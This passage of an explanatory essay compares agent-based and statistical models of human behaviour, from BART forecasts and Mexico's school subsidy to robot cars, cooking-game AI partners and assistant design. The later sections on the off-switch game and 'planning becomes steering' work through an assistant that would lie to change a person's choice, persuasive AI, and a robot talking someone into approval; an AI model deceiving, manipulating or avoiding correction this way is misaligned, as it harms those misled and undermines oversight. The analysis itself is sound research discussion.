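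McFadden also concedes in Access Magazine that his team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". It overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport, and how many would still take the bus once BART was running. The forecast for bus and BART together was 21.2%, against an actual 18.4%. The Boltzmann rule tends to make this kind of mistake with similar options, as it did with the two identical trains, but the figures don't show how much of the error came from the rule.

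The model could make a forecast because BART combined familiar features in a new way. Commuters already weighed time, cost and walking when they chose between a car and a bus. But this was one forecast of one railway, and a match to within 0.1 points must have involved some luck.

### A school subsidy that families had not yet received

Mexico's PROGRESA programme provided a stricter test because it randomly assigned 320 poor rural villages to receive payments and 186 to a control group. From autumn 1998, eligible families in the first group received money for each child in grades 3 to 9 who attended at least 85% of school days. Total payments came to about a quarter of average family income.

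In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (2003; published in 2006 as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*), Todd and Wolpin tried to predict the effect using only families that had not received the money. In their model, parents decide each year whether to have another child and whether each child goes to school, works or stays at home. Parents value consumption and their children's schooling and time at home, and they take later years into account.

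The direct cost of schooling did not vary in the data, so a statistician could not extrapolate from past prices. Todd and Wolpin used children's wages instead, because a family that sends a child to school gives up what the child could earn. Suppose that 65% of children attend school where a child can earn 6,000 pesos a year, and 75% attend where a child can earn 4,000 (the numbers are invented). Where children can earn 6,000, a school subsidy of 2,000 pesos a year reduces the family's net loss to 4,000, so attendance should rise to about 75%.

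This reasoning assumes that parents treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of a child's wages. Todd and Wolpin mention a rival model by Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago that lets the two have different effects. Todd and Wolpin couldn't do the same because it would have required data from families already receiving the subsidy.

The model predicted that 74.9% of girls aged 12 to 15 would attend school with the subsidy, and 74.4% did. For boys, it predicted 77.1%, and the actual figure was 76.3%. It did worse with children who had finished primary school but were behind for their age, overestimating girls' attendance by 7.2 percentage points and boys' by 8.4.

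The model was less accurate about the effect of the subsidy, at least for boys. The experiment raised attendance among girls aged 12 to 15 by 7.9 to 10.3 points, depending on which groups are compared, and the model's estimates were within that range or slightly below it. The model predicted an effect of similar size for boys, but in 1998 boys' attendance was only 3.8 points higher in the subsidised villages than in the control villages, and most estimates of the effect on boys were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

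The model could predict boys' attendance almost correctly and still get the subsidy's effect wrong, because two errors offset each other. Its predictions for unsubsidised children of this age tended to be a few points too low, and overestimating the subsidy's effect would have made up the difference. Todd and Wolpin kept the subsidised families out of the fitting, but their test wasn't blind in the way McFadden's was, because the first version of their paper dates from 2002, after the experiment had produced its results.

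The fitted model can also compare schemes that the experiment didn't include. Todd and Wolpin estimate that the actual subsidy, if available throughout a marriage, would add about half a year to the average child's schooling. Moving the money for the early grades into larger payments from the sixth grade onwards would increase that gain by about a quarter at the same cost. A grant of 5,000 pesos a year with no attendance condition would achieve about a fifth of the original gain and cost roughly ten times as much. The experiment tested only one schedule, so it supports these estimates only indirectly.

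### Statistical models of the same families

Chen (2018), in *Evaluating Conditional Cash Transfer Policies with Machine Learning Methods*, tested five statistical methods on almost the same task. Chen trained each method on unsubsidised children, then used it to predict which subsidised children would attend school. All five had a smaller average error than the agent model. The table compares the agent model with AdaBoost, the best of the five, which combines many weak predictors into a stronger one. Positive numbers mean the prediction was too high.

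| Group | Agent model's error (points) | AdaBoost's error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Girls 6–11 | −1.4 | 1.1 |
| Boys 6–11 | −1.6 | 0.8 |
| Girls 12–15 | 0.5 | 5.4 |
| Boys 12–15 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Girls 12–15, behind in school | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Boys 12–15, behind in school | 1.3 | −3.1 |
| Older girls, behind, finished primary | 7.2 | 0.0 |
| Older boys, behind, finished primary | 8.4 | −2.4 |
| Average size of error | 2.8 | 2.2 |

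AdaBoost's lead comes mostly from the last two groups. In the four groups above them, the agent model's average error was 0.9 points, compared with 3.2 for AdaBoost. Because the groups overlap, a boy in the last one is in three of the eight, and the average gives extra weight to the children the agent model predicted worst. The samples also differed slightly, because Chen kept some children whom Todd and Wolpin had dropped to reduce computing time.

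A more serious problem is that two of the five methods produced decision trees that left out household income. As Chen points out, those trees can't reflect any effect of the subsidy. Yet both had an average error of about 2.5 points, lower than the agent model's 2.8.

One of the two trees predicted that 80% of subsidised girls aged 12 to 15 would attend, and 76% did. But in the unsubsidised groups only 67% to 71% of girls that age attended. The programme had chosen the villages at random, so the tree would probably have predicted about 80% without the subsidy too, roughly ten points too high. This is probably because the tree predicts the more common outcome for every child of a given type, which inflates predicted attendance wherever most children attend. The subsidy happened to raise actual attendance towards the inflated figure.

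Chen concludes that Lucas's objection to forecasting from past behaviour has very little force in this case. The scores don't justify that conclusion, since a model whose predictions can't change with the subsidy scored well. Comparing the subsidy's predicted and actual effects would provide better evidence.

Chen also simulated each family from the year of marriage to the last survey. The agent model's attendance figures stayed within 10 points of the actual figures in every group, while some statistical models were off by as much as 30 because their errors about income and births accumulated. But the simulated families had not received the subsidy, so this tests the models' accuracy over many years, not their ability to predict a response to a new policy.

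Todd and Wolpin describe two earlier comparisons. In one, Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise studied a firm that in 1982 offered workers over 55 a bonus to retire. An agent model fitted to data from before the offer forecast the offer's effect better than a standard statistical model did. In the other, Keane and Wolpin forecast the later occupations of young men, with no change in the rules the men faced. Their agent model was more accurate than the statistical model for white-collar jobs but less accurate for blue-collar ones.

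A harder test is to use data from one country to make predictions for another. *Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference* (2018) uses the Mexican experiment and background data from Morocco to recommend a payment scheme for Morocco, then scores the recommendations against a randomised trial there. According to a review, *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), economists' agent models have given better recommendations than black-box methods when researchers took such payments to new places. A model only has to rank the schemes correctly to give a good recommendation, so it can do this even if its attendance figures are fairly inaccurate.

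### Merging in front of a simulated driver

A robot has to predict how people will respond to its actions, some of which it may never have tried. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, studied this with a robot car on a three-lane road. Trucks block the middle and right lanes ahead, and a human driver is coming up from behind. The robot does best by moving into the left lane in front of the driver, who will slow down to avoid a crash. A robot that doesn't predict this waits for her to pass and loses time.

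All the "humans" in the study were computer programs. The basic driver's goals were to make progress, keep its distance from other cars, stay in its lane and drive smoothly. It had access to the robot's plan and chose the best response over the next five steps. The agent model correctly assumed all of this and had to learn only the weight of each goal. The statistical model was a neural network that predicted the driver's actions from the cars' recent movements and the robot's plan. Both models started with recordings of the driver driving alone.

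Using the agent model, the robot merged in front of the human driver before the model had any data on interactions between the two cars. The model had learnt a weight for avoiding collisions from her solo driving, and this was enough to predict that she would make room. With more data, the robot merged sooner.

The neural network's results depended on which data it received. Recordings of the robot cruising near the driver at constant speed didn't help, because she never had to make much room. Data from the robot's own attempts didn't help either. The network didn't predict that she would slow down, so the robot never tried to merge and never collected the data that would have corrected the network. The network matched the agent model only when Swamy and colleagues added examples of the best possible driving, which a real robot wouldn't have, and even then it needed about ten times as much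 data. A model-free method, which learnt the robot's actions by trial and error without predicting the driver, needed several orders of magnitude more data and still did much worse.

The agent model had an advantage in these tests because the driver behaved exactly as it assumed. Swamy and colleagues repeated the test with eight altered drivers. One had blind spots, one planned only a single step ahead, one braked in panic when a car came close behind, and one aggressively tried to stay in front of the robot. The agent model still did better at first. With more data, the neural network matched it in most cases but never did better.

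The agent model won because its error happened to compensate for the robot's short-sighted planning, not because it predicted these drivers better. It wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down a good deal. The robot planned only a few steps ahead, and over that distance merging in front of her wasn't worth it. The wrong prediction made merging look worthwhile, so the robot merged, which turned out to be the better choice over the whole trip. Swamy and colleagues warn that such errors could make things worse in another task, and expect neural networks to win on average given enough of the right data.

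They also trained both models on the basic driver and then tested them on the altered ones without retraining. The agent model generally did better again. But three of the alterations slowed the driver, which made merging easier, so the agent model benefited from having the robot merge whatever the driver did. The study is good evidence that a model with goals can extrapolate from weak interactions to strong ones, but much weaker evidence that such a model would predict real drivers accurately.

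### Gambles that the model has not seen

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, ran a broader comparison using data from 44 groups of real people in 14 earlier papers. Each participant had stated the sure amount of money they valued as much as a gamble with two possible prizes.

Their two main agent models were expected utility, fitted with one parameter, and prospect theory, fitted with four. In expected utility, a person weights the value of each prize by its true probability, while prospect theory distorts the probabilities. The statistical methods were a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kernel regression, which relies most on similar gambles in the data.

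When the training and test data came from the same group, both statistical methods beat both agent models in 38 of the 44 groups. On average, prospect theory's error was 6% larger than the random forest's, and expected utility's was 21% larger.

Andrews and colleagues then fitted each model to one group and tested it on another. Some groups are harder to predict than others, so they used the ratio

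(error on the new group after fitting to another group) / (smallest error of any compared model fitted to the new group itself)

A ratio of 1 means that the model predicted just as well when fitted to another group's data. Across all pairs of groups, the middle 90% of ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest therefore transferred as well as prospect theory in its best cases, but much worse in its bad ones.

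The random forest had trouble when the gambles changed, but no special trouble when only the people did. Thirty of the groups came from a single study that asked people in different countries about nearly identical gambles, and among those groups the statistical methods and the agent models had almost the same range of errors. These results count against the explanation that the random forest did poorly because its flexibility let it learn quirks of one group of people.

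A small example from the paper shows why. Suppose the only training case is an even chance of 10 or nothing, which people value at 3. A decision tree trained on this case predicts 3 for every gamble. People value a gamble with a 10% chance of 20 and a 90% chance of 10 at 11. Expected utility, fitted to the same training case, predicts just under 11, but the tree predicts 3, even though the worst possible outcome is 10.

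The gambles alone predicted much of the difference in error between the two kinds of model. If every gamble in the training data had the same pair of prizes, the random forest's error on a new group was typically about 5.5 times prospect theory's. Otherwise it was about 1.4 times prospect theory's.

The statistical methods had some disadvantages in this test. They learnt from only one group at a time, and the gap narrowed when Andrews and colleagues trained every model on three groups. They also used default settings, although tuning the settings within the training group made transfer worse. Psychologists developed prospect theory to explain choices between gambles, so it incorporated knowledge from earlier experiments that the random forest lacked. That is a legitimate advantage for anyone who has such a theory, but many kinds of behaviour have no theory as well developed. The 2025 review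 calls for more evidence on how widely the result applies.

### A language model trained on experiments

One response to poor transfer is to train a statistical model on many more settings. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) did this in *Centaur* by fitting a language model to people's choices in a large collection of psychology experiments. They reported that it predicted new participants' choices better than existing cognitive models and generalised to tasks with a new cover story or a changed structure.

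Giving a task a new cover story is a milder change than altering its structure, because the same choices still earn the same rewards. The model's training data includes so many experiments, however, that it's hard to know whether the model is extrapolating to a new task or has seen something similar.

Critics have questioned how much such a model explains. One response is titled "Centaur: A model without a theory", and *Not Even Wrong* (2025) is about the limits of prediction as explanation. Someone who has to plan around people can accept a model that explains nothing, as long as its predictions change when people's choices do. A researcher could check this by giving participants a different goal and keeping the rest of the task the same. If people's choices changed but the model's predictions didn't, the model would have learnt patterns in the choices but not how they depend on the goal.

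### Which changes favour which model

Andrews and colleagues' distinction between new gambles and new people also makes sense of the other results. BART, the school subsidy and the retirement bonus all put people in new situations, where agent models look best because they can predict responses from trade-offs people have already made. When situations stay the same and data are plentiful, statistical models are usually a little more accurate.

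Neither kind of model has a clear advantage when applied to people unlike those it was fitted to. If an agent model is fitted to one country and used in another, its predictions still reflect the first country's tastes, just as a random forest's do. The agent model's assumptions can also lead to confident but wrong predictions about particular kinds of people, as they did for boys in Mexico and the aggressive driver.

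An agent model helps more in a new situation when past data cover that situation poorly. A city that has closed dozens of bridges could use its records to predict quite well how walkers will respond to the next closure. A city with only one bridge and no earlier closures would need some assumption about what walkers want.

Most of these tests changed a variable that the agent model already included, such as a price, a travel time or a prize. The effects of a change in wording would be much harder to predict with such a model. On the disease question, a simple count of how people answered each version would predict answers much better than an agent model whose rewards depend only on outcomes.

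## Planning around people with a model known to be wrong

A self-driving car that merges in front of another driver relies on a prediction that she will brake, and she may hit the car if the prediction is wrong. A system that plans with a model of people also tends to choose the actions for which the model is too optimistic, a problem that prediction alone doesn't have.

### Choosing a plan by how people will respond

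Engineers traditionally had self-driving cars treat other cars as moving obstacles, predict their paths and stay out of the way. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* describes the result as physically safe but defensive and opaque. A car that plans this way merges behind the other driver. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, had the car plan for its own effect on her instead:

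best plan = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H\*(x, u_R))

u_H\*(x, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

Here x is the current situation, u_R is the car's plan and u_H is what the driver does. For each plan, the car predicts what the driver would do if she pursued her own reward function, R_H. It then scores the plan and her response together by its own objective, R_R. The researchers assume the driver is noisily rational when they infer R_H, but the planner treats her response as the best one available to her.

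The car merged ahead of a driver because its model predicted that she would brake. Sadigh and colleagues report that it also blocked two lanes to get people to move to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that the other driver would go first. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres as signals. A user study suggested that the car could change what drivers did. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes the interaction as a game in which the car leads and the person follows. Real drivers may try to lead too, for instance by closing the gap to make the car abandon a merge.

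Suppose that merging ahead of another driver saves the car 10 seconds if she brakes and loses it 40 if she doesn't, because the car has to abort (the numbers are invented). Waiting neither saves nor loses time. Merging is then worthwhile only if the chance that she brakes is above 80%. If the model puts that chance at 95%, merging appears to save 7.5 seconds on average. If the true chance is 70%, merging loses 5 seconds on average. A car that always waited would lose no time from the same error in its model.

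### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

If a planner compares 100 equally good plans and picks the one with the highest estimated value, it picks the one with the largest error in its favour. If the estimates have independent errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the largest of the 100 errors is about 2.5 on average. The chosen plan will therefore be about 2.5 worse than it looked, on average, even though the estimates were unbiased. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. The average overestimate grows with the number of plans compared, from about 1.5 for 10 plans to 3.2 for 1,000.

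Planning with an inexact model is still worth doing if the plans differ in true value. If the true values and the errors in estimating them both have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 100 plans will seem about 3.5 better than average. About half of that difference is real, and the rest is error.

A planner can correct for errors in its estimates by moving each estimate towards the average, and moving less reliable estimates further. For example, a familiar plan might look 1.5 better than average, with a typical error of 0.5, while an unfamiliar plan looks 3 better, with a typical error of 2. After the correction, the familiar plan is estimated to be 1.2 better than average and the unfamiliar one 0.6, so the planner should prefer the familiar plan. This correction requires knowing how large the errors are. For plans that depend on people, the errors are likely to be largest when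 the plan would put people in a situation that nobody has recorded.

### Cooking with a partner who makes mistakes

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to test how much a wrong model of a partner matters. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup served earns the team 20 points.

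Wrongly expecting the other player to play perfectly does more harm in a shared task than in a contest. In the paper's contest example, the AI prepares for the strongest reply and expects 3 points, but gets 7 because the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative example, it counts on the person's best move and expects 8 points, but gets 1.

Carroll and colleagues trained some AI partners to play with copies of themselves or in a small group of similar AIs. These partners learnt to expect a skilled player who shared their habits. Another partner trained with a model that copied the moves of real people. The researchers had about 16 games between people for each kitchen, and built this model from half of them. They used the other half to build a second model, which stood in for people in simulated tests. Both models were purely statistical, so the study shows whether expecting human play helps,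 but not whether describing people by their goals and beliefs would help more.

The AIs that trained among themselves did very well with each other and much worse with the stand-in. The result was similar but weaker in tests with 60 real people, each of whom played with only one kind of AI. The partner trained on the human model scored higher than the others in three of the five kitchens, and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, but the researchers had removed 41 games, either because they were broken off or because the person mostly watched the AI or got in its way. When they put the uncooperative games back, the advantage over the AI trained with copies of itself narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

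The other partners made mistakes because they had wrong expectations about people. In one kitchen, the AI trained with copies of itself used only the top pot, and waited there while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it acted as if everyone would walk in the same direction, and kept colliding with the person until she gave way. People partly compensated by learning the AI's habits, which may explain why the gap was smaller than in simulation.

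Carroll and colleagues also tried a planner that searched for the best actions given a model of its partner. It did well with an exact model of the stand-in. It did much worse with the other human model, built from different games in the same kitchen, because the two cooks often got stuck in a loop until the game ended. Both cooks always took the action that looked best or most likely, so neither broke the loop. A little randomness might have prevented the worst of this, but the result shows how badly a planner can do with a model that is only somewhat wrong.

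### Training with many kinds of partner

Carroll and colleagues also considered whether the human model helped only because its erratic behaviour forced the AI to cope with more situations. They thought this unlikely, but later work gives it some support.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 AIs separately to play a cooking game and saved copies of each at beginner, middling and expert level. They then trained a new partner to play well with all the copies. In a study with 114 people, this partner scored higher than one trained with a model of human play, and people preferred it. When the researchers left out the beginner and middling copies, soups delivered with a simulated human fell from 10.6 to 4.7. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also found, in a study with 40 people, that practice with varied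 and imperfect partners helps.

The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the human model, which was built from half of only five recorded games per kitchen. The method also has a weakness, which is that every AI in the pool aims for the highest score, and adding more variety of this kind doesn't fix that. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. The AI partner adds onions anyway, which makes the soup worthless. The paper proposes adding partners with different preferences to the pool, even preferences that lower the score. This requires deciding in advance which preferences people might have.

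Training an AI in varied kitchens can replace some of the variety in its training partners. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained an AI only with itself, but in a huge number of computer-generated kitchens, an experiment like one Carroll and colleagues had suggested. When tested with 80 people in kitchens it had never seen, the AI outscored Strouse's kind of partner, which had trained in those kitchens. It scored lower than the best specialised method, but people rated it the better partner, and it bumped into them less. Jha and colleagues suggest that adapting to people may lower the score when those people play badly.

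Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an AI with varied partners and kitchens. The AI also had to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which depends partly on what the partner does. It scored higher than five earlier methods in a study with 73 people. Its internal state also reflected how skilled its partner was, although nobody had given it a model of how people think.

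These results suggest that a planner doesn't need an accurate model of people to work well with them if it has practised with enough kinds of partner. But the designers knew the goal, and both players shared it. Strouse and colleagues point out that their method needs a known, fixed reward function and isn't designed to infer what people want.

### Losing confidence while watching

A robot that does use an agent model can watch for signs that the model is failing. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, do this by reinterpreting β. It usually measures how reliably a person pursues her goal. They treat it as a measure of how well the robot's model explains what she is doing, and update it after every movement:

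new belief in β ∝ P(her action, given β) × old belief in β

Take a robot that considers only two values (the numbers are invented). It gives a probability of 0.9 to β = 5, which makes a person's movements very predictable, and 0.1 to β = 0.1, which makes them nearly random. She can step towards her supposed goal or away from it, and stepping towards it is better by 1. She steps away. The probability of that is 1 / (1 + exp(5)), or 0.7%, if β is 5, and 47.5% if β is 0.1. The new probability of β = 5 is therefore

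(0.9 × 0.007) / (0.9 × 0.007 + 0.1 × 0.475) ≈ 0.11

Before this step, the robot would have given her a 95% chance of moving towards the goal. Afterwards, it gives her a 58% chance. Its predictions of where she will be a few seconds later spread out, so it keeps further away from her. Its confidence recovers more slowly than it falls, since she would have to take seven steps towards the goal to bring the probability back to 0.9.

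The robot in the study was a small drone sharing a room with a person on foot. It used about ten values of β and gave older observations less weight, so that its confidence in its model of the person could change as their behavior did. It calculated how likely the person was to be in its way at each future moment, with a margin for its own flying errors, and rejected any path where that chance exceeded 1% at any moment. The chance of a collision over the whole path could exceed 1%, but the drone kept replanning as the person moved.

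Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to three simulated drones, one that adapted β and two that kept it fixed at 0.05 or 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well. When people walked round a coffee spill that the drones didn't know about, the adaptive drone usually kept further away and arrived sooner than both others. When people walked to an unknown goal, it kept about the same distance as the others but finished several seconds faster. The recorded walkers couldn't react to the drone, and the method assumes that people don't, so these tests provide little evidence about cases like merging in traffic. Researchers are still developing the idea, for example in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026).

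A low β can also misrepresent someone whose goal is unknown. It models her as wandering, when she may be walking steadily towards something that isn't on the robot's list. If each step is equally likely to go left or right, the chance of ten steps to the left in a row is about 0.1%, well under the drone's 1% limit. The drone would treat a spot ten steps to her left as safe, even if she was heading straight for it. Replanning reduces the danger, but only if the drone can move away in time.

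### Noticing that no goal fits

A learner that must choose from a fixed list of goals can become confident in the wrong one. Suppose a robot knows three places a person might be going, thinks them equally likely and assumes that β is 5. She takes a step that is worse than the alternative for all three places, by 1 for the first two and by 0.5 for the third. Under the robot's model, the probability of that step is 0.7% if she is going to the first place, the same for the second, and 7.6% for the third. After rescaling, the robot is 85% sure that she is going to the third place, although the step was very unlikely for that goal too.

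The remedy is to include the possibility that none of the goals is right. If the robot initially gives this a 10% probability and assumes that someone with an unknown goal is equally likely to step either way, the probability of "none of these" rises to 65% after the step. The robot can then slow down or ask her where she is going.

Andreea Bobu and colleagues applied this idea to robot arms that learn from people's corrections. When a person pushes the arm, the robot normally infers which features in its model, such as distance from the table, would explain the push. If none explains it well, the robot should learn little or nothing from the push. Otherwise, if the model leaves out distance from a laptop, someone who moves the arm away from the laptop could teach the robot to stay closer to the table.

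A misfit between the model and the person can be detected only if the person's behaviour is unlikely under every goal on the list. If the model assumed that the woman in the earlier example enjoyed her dull work, her 99 days of it would not reveal a misfit.

### Planning with several models

When the evidence doesn't settle which model is right, the planner can keep several. In the merging example, suppose that one model gives a 95% chance that the driver will brake, another gives 70%, and the car weights them equally. The average is 82.5%, so merging gains 1.25 seconds on average and the car should merge, though the margin is small. A more cautious planner might choose the plan with the best worst case, which is to wait, because merging loses 5 seconds on average if the second model is right.

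The car could also edge towards the lane to test whether she will brake. If the test takes 1 second and is reliable, the car gains about 7 seconds on average, far more than by merging straight away. She brakes 82.5% of the time, and the car gains 9 seconds. Otherwise it moves back and loses 1. Sadigh and colleagues applied the same principle in a companion project by rewarding the car for reducing its uncertainty about the driver. A planner with a single model has less reason to test the driver, because it doesn't allow for the possibility that the model is wrong.

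Averaging also reduces the optimiser's curse. If four models make independent errors, averaging them halves the typical error and the resulting overestimate of the best-looking plan. However, models of people often share assumptions. Four models that leave out habit will all predict that a driver will react to a closed road, and their agreement may make the planner overconfident.

### Letting the person decide

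The system can also leave the decision to the person. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a simple version of this called the off-switch game. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to stop it. Only the person knows how much the action is worth to her.

Suppose a robot believes an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to a person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If she always decides correctly, asking her first is worth 6 on average, because she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. As long as she never errs and asking doesn't reduce the value of the outcome, asking can't be worse than acting at once or switching off, whatever the robot expects.

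Now suppose that she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Asking is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

At an error rate of 10%, asking is worth 5, which is still better than acting at once. Asking stops being the best option when the error rate reaches 40%. In general, when the possible gain and loss are the same size, a robot should ask rather than act as long as the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot.

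This approach is weak because the robot uses its own model to estimate both error rates. If its model gives a 95% chance that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and asking someone who errs 10% of the time is worth 8.5, so the robot acts without asking her. If the true chance was 60%, asking was worth 5 and acting only 2. An overconfident model therefore makes the robot less likely to ask for correction when it needs it.

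When a person does something the robot can't explain, the robot could treat β as a measure of her reliability, lower it, and defer to her less. Fisac and colleagues treat β as the robot's confidence in its own model, so lowering it is a reason to defer more. Her behaviour alone doesn't show which reading is right, so a designer who wants the robot to stay correctable has to build in the second one.

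### When planning becomes steering

A planner that predicts people's responses can also choose actions to produce the responses it wants. Backing up at an intersection is a harmless example, but the same calculation can favour deception. Suppose an assistant's objective is to get the colleague onto the train. If the detour is worth −6 to her, the train is worth −5 and β is 1, the model predicts that she takes the train 73% of the time. If the assistant falsely tells her that the detour takes 90 minutes, the detour looks worth −9 to her and the probability rises to 98%. Because the model represents her beliefs, the planner can calculate how changing them would change what she does, and it will choose the lie unless its objective penalises lying.

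Conversational AI can already influence people considerably. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and human persuaders discussed political issues by text with members of the British public. The AI changed people's stated views by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, and by 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers did. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by about 21p compared with a neutral chat, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7p.

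The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it provided. It wrote about 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and only tied with coached debaters. People mostly failed to notice inaccurate claims, which were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

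These systems didn't calculate each person's response from a model of her goals, so the study is evidence about how far AI can influence people, not about the kind of planning Sadigh and colleagues describe. It does suggest that a planner may be able to change someone's choices even if its model is too crude to predict them well. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports conflicting results on whether tailoring messages to the individual helps much, whereas several studies found that including facts does.

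When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on participants' views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they found no effect on a new decision about donating. The participants had also chosen to take part in online studies, and the typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes. But a short-lived effect is enough for a system that needs someone's permission now. Requiring a robot to ask before acting is a weaker safeguard if the robot can also talk the person into saying yes.

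### A planner that ignores its influence

One proposal, a decision rule called LCDT, would stop a system from planning to influence people at all. The system still predicts people's choices, but it assumes that its own actions don't affect them, so it uses the same prediction for every action it considers. The assistant would expect the colleague to take the train 73% of the time whether or not it lied to her, so it would expect no gain from lying.

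The rule removes helpful influence along with harmful influence. The assistant would also have no reason to tell her that the road is closed or send her the new timetable. A car following the rule would go back to treating drivers much like moving obstacles. If drivers slow down by chance 10% of the time, the car would calculate that merging ahead loses an average of 35 seconds, so it would wait for a gap.

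The predictions can also stop making sense. If the assistant cancels her train ticket, its model still predicts that she will set out for the train 73% of the time. Someone would also have to specify which parts of the world count as agents. If these include the system's own later decisions, the system can hardly carry out a plan with several steps. For these reasons, supporters of the rule have mainly considered it for narrower jobs, such as simulating how people would answer a question.

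LCDT keeps the system from seeking influence, but it doesn't prevent influence either. A system that ignores its effect on people can't plan to avoid harming them through it. The car, for example, wouldn't foresee that a sudden move could make a nervous driver swerve. A designer could instead allow some kinds of influence, such as giving people true and relevant information, and forbid others. But 37 accurate claims in one conversation might all be allowed and still leave someone unable to judge which ones matter.

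## Ways for an AI system to represent people

The designer of an assistant has to decide what it will represent about its user. The designer can use one model to predict the user, plan around her and learn what she wants, or use several. Some systems may work with almost no model of people. The table compares eight designs.

| Design | What it represents | What it suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
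| One agent model | Goals, beliefs and a planner | Narrow tasks | It mistakes lapses for wants |
| Separate models of behaviour and endorsement | What she will do, and what she would approve of | All three tasks | Someone must decide what counts as approval |
| Agent model with a learned correction | Goals, plus a pattern of departures from them | Prediction | The correction may remove something she wants |
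| Several levels of description | Goals, with habits and cues underneath | Prediction and planning | It changes level at the wrong time |
| Language model | Patterns in what people write | Interpreting people | It expects people to be too rational or too agreeable |
| Artificial intentional stance | People as other people describe them | Learning wants | The description breaks under hard optimisation |
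| Norms of a role | The duties of a good assistant | Deciding how to help | The norms have gaps, and people dispute them |
| No model of people, where possible | The task | Technical work | It can do little that involves people |

### One model for a user who procrastinates

Suppose a woman has a report due on Friday that will take her about four hours. On Monday she asks her calendar assistant to keep Tuesday morning free for it. She made the same request for each of her last ten reports, but eight times she deleted the booking on the day and wrote the report on Thursday night.

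An assistant with a single agent model treats those ten choices as evidence of what she wants. With β at 1, it infers from eight late starts and two early ones that a late start is worth ln(8/2), or about 1.4, more to her than an early one. It predicts an 80% chance of another late start, which is sensible. But it uses the same reward function to decide how to help, so it gives Tuesday morning to a colleague who wants a meeting and books Thursday night for the report, leaving her no chance to start early. Her record becomes nine late starts in eleven, and unless the assistant accounts for its own role in the latest one, it becomes more confident that she likes working at night.

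A single agent model of a person is good enough for finding her a meeting room, because she has few systematic biases about rooms and can easily correct a bad choice.

### What she will do and what she would endorse

A designer could instead give the assistant two models. One predicts what she will do under each plan. The other estimates what she would endorse, using evidence such as her request on Monday and her complaints on Friday. The assistant then picks the plan whose predicted results she would most approve of. Suppose an early start is worth 10 by her own standards:

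| Plan | Chance of an early start | Cost to her | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book Tuesday as usual | 20% | 0 | 2 |
| Book Tuesday with a colleague who is also writing | 60% | 2 | 4 |
| Lock her other software until she finishes | 90% | 8 | 1 |

The assistant proposes the session with the colleague. An assistant that only wanted an early start would have locked her software.

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar split for language models. A model that simulates people should keep human habits such as sacrificing quality to save effort, and a model built to meet people's expectations should lose them.

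The design still depends on two uncertain estimates. She has never tried working beside a colleague, so the 60% estimate can't be based on her record alone. Her request on Monday may not be the best guide to what she would endorse. Perhaps she writes better under pressure and asks for Tuesday mornings out of guilt.

Charlie Steiner doubts that a system can keep values separate from the rest of its thinking. In *The AI is the model*, he points out that people want things like going to the gym, and that the concept of a "gym" depends on how humans divide up the world. A function that scored every possible history of the world would avoid such concepts, but it would be far too large to build or use. The planner would instead have to keep consulting the model of the person, and training the whole system together would fit each part to the others. This is a serious problem for a general-purpose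 helper, but it matters less for a calendar, because a designer can list the few outcomes that count.

### An agent model with a correction

Another approach keeps the ordinary agent model and learns a correction for whatever it gets wrong. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, describes people's choices in games this way:

human choice = choice of a fully rational player + δ

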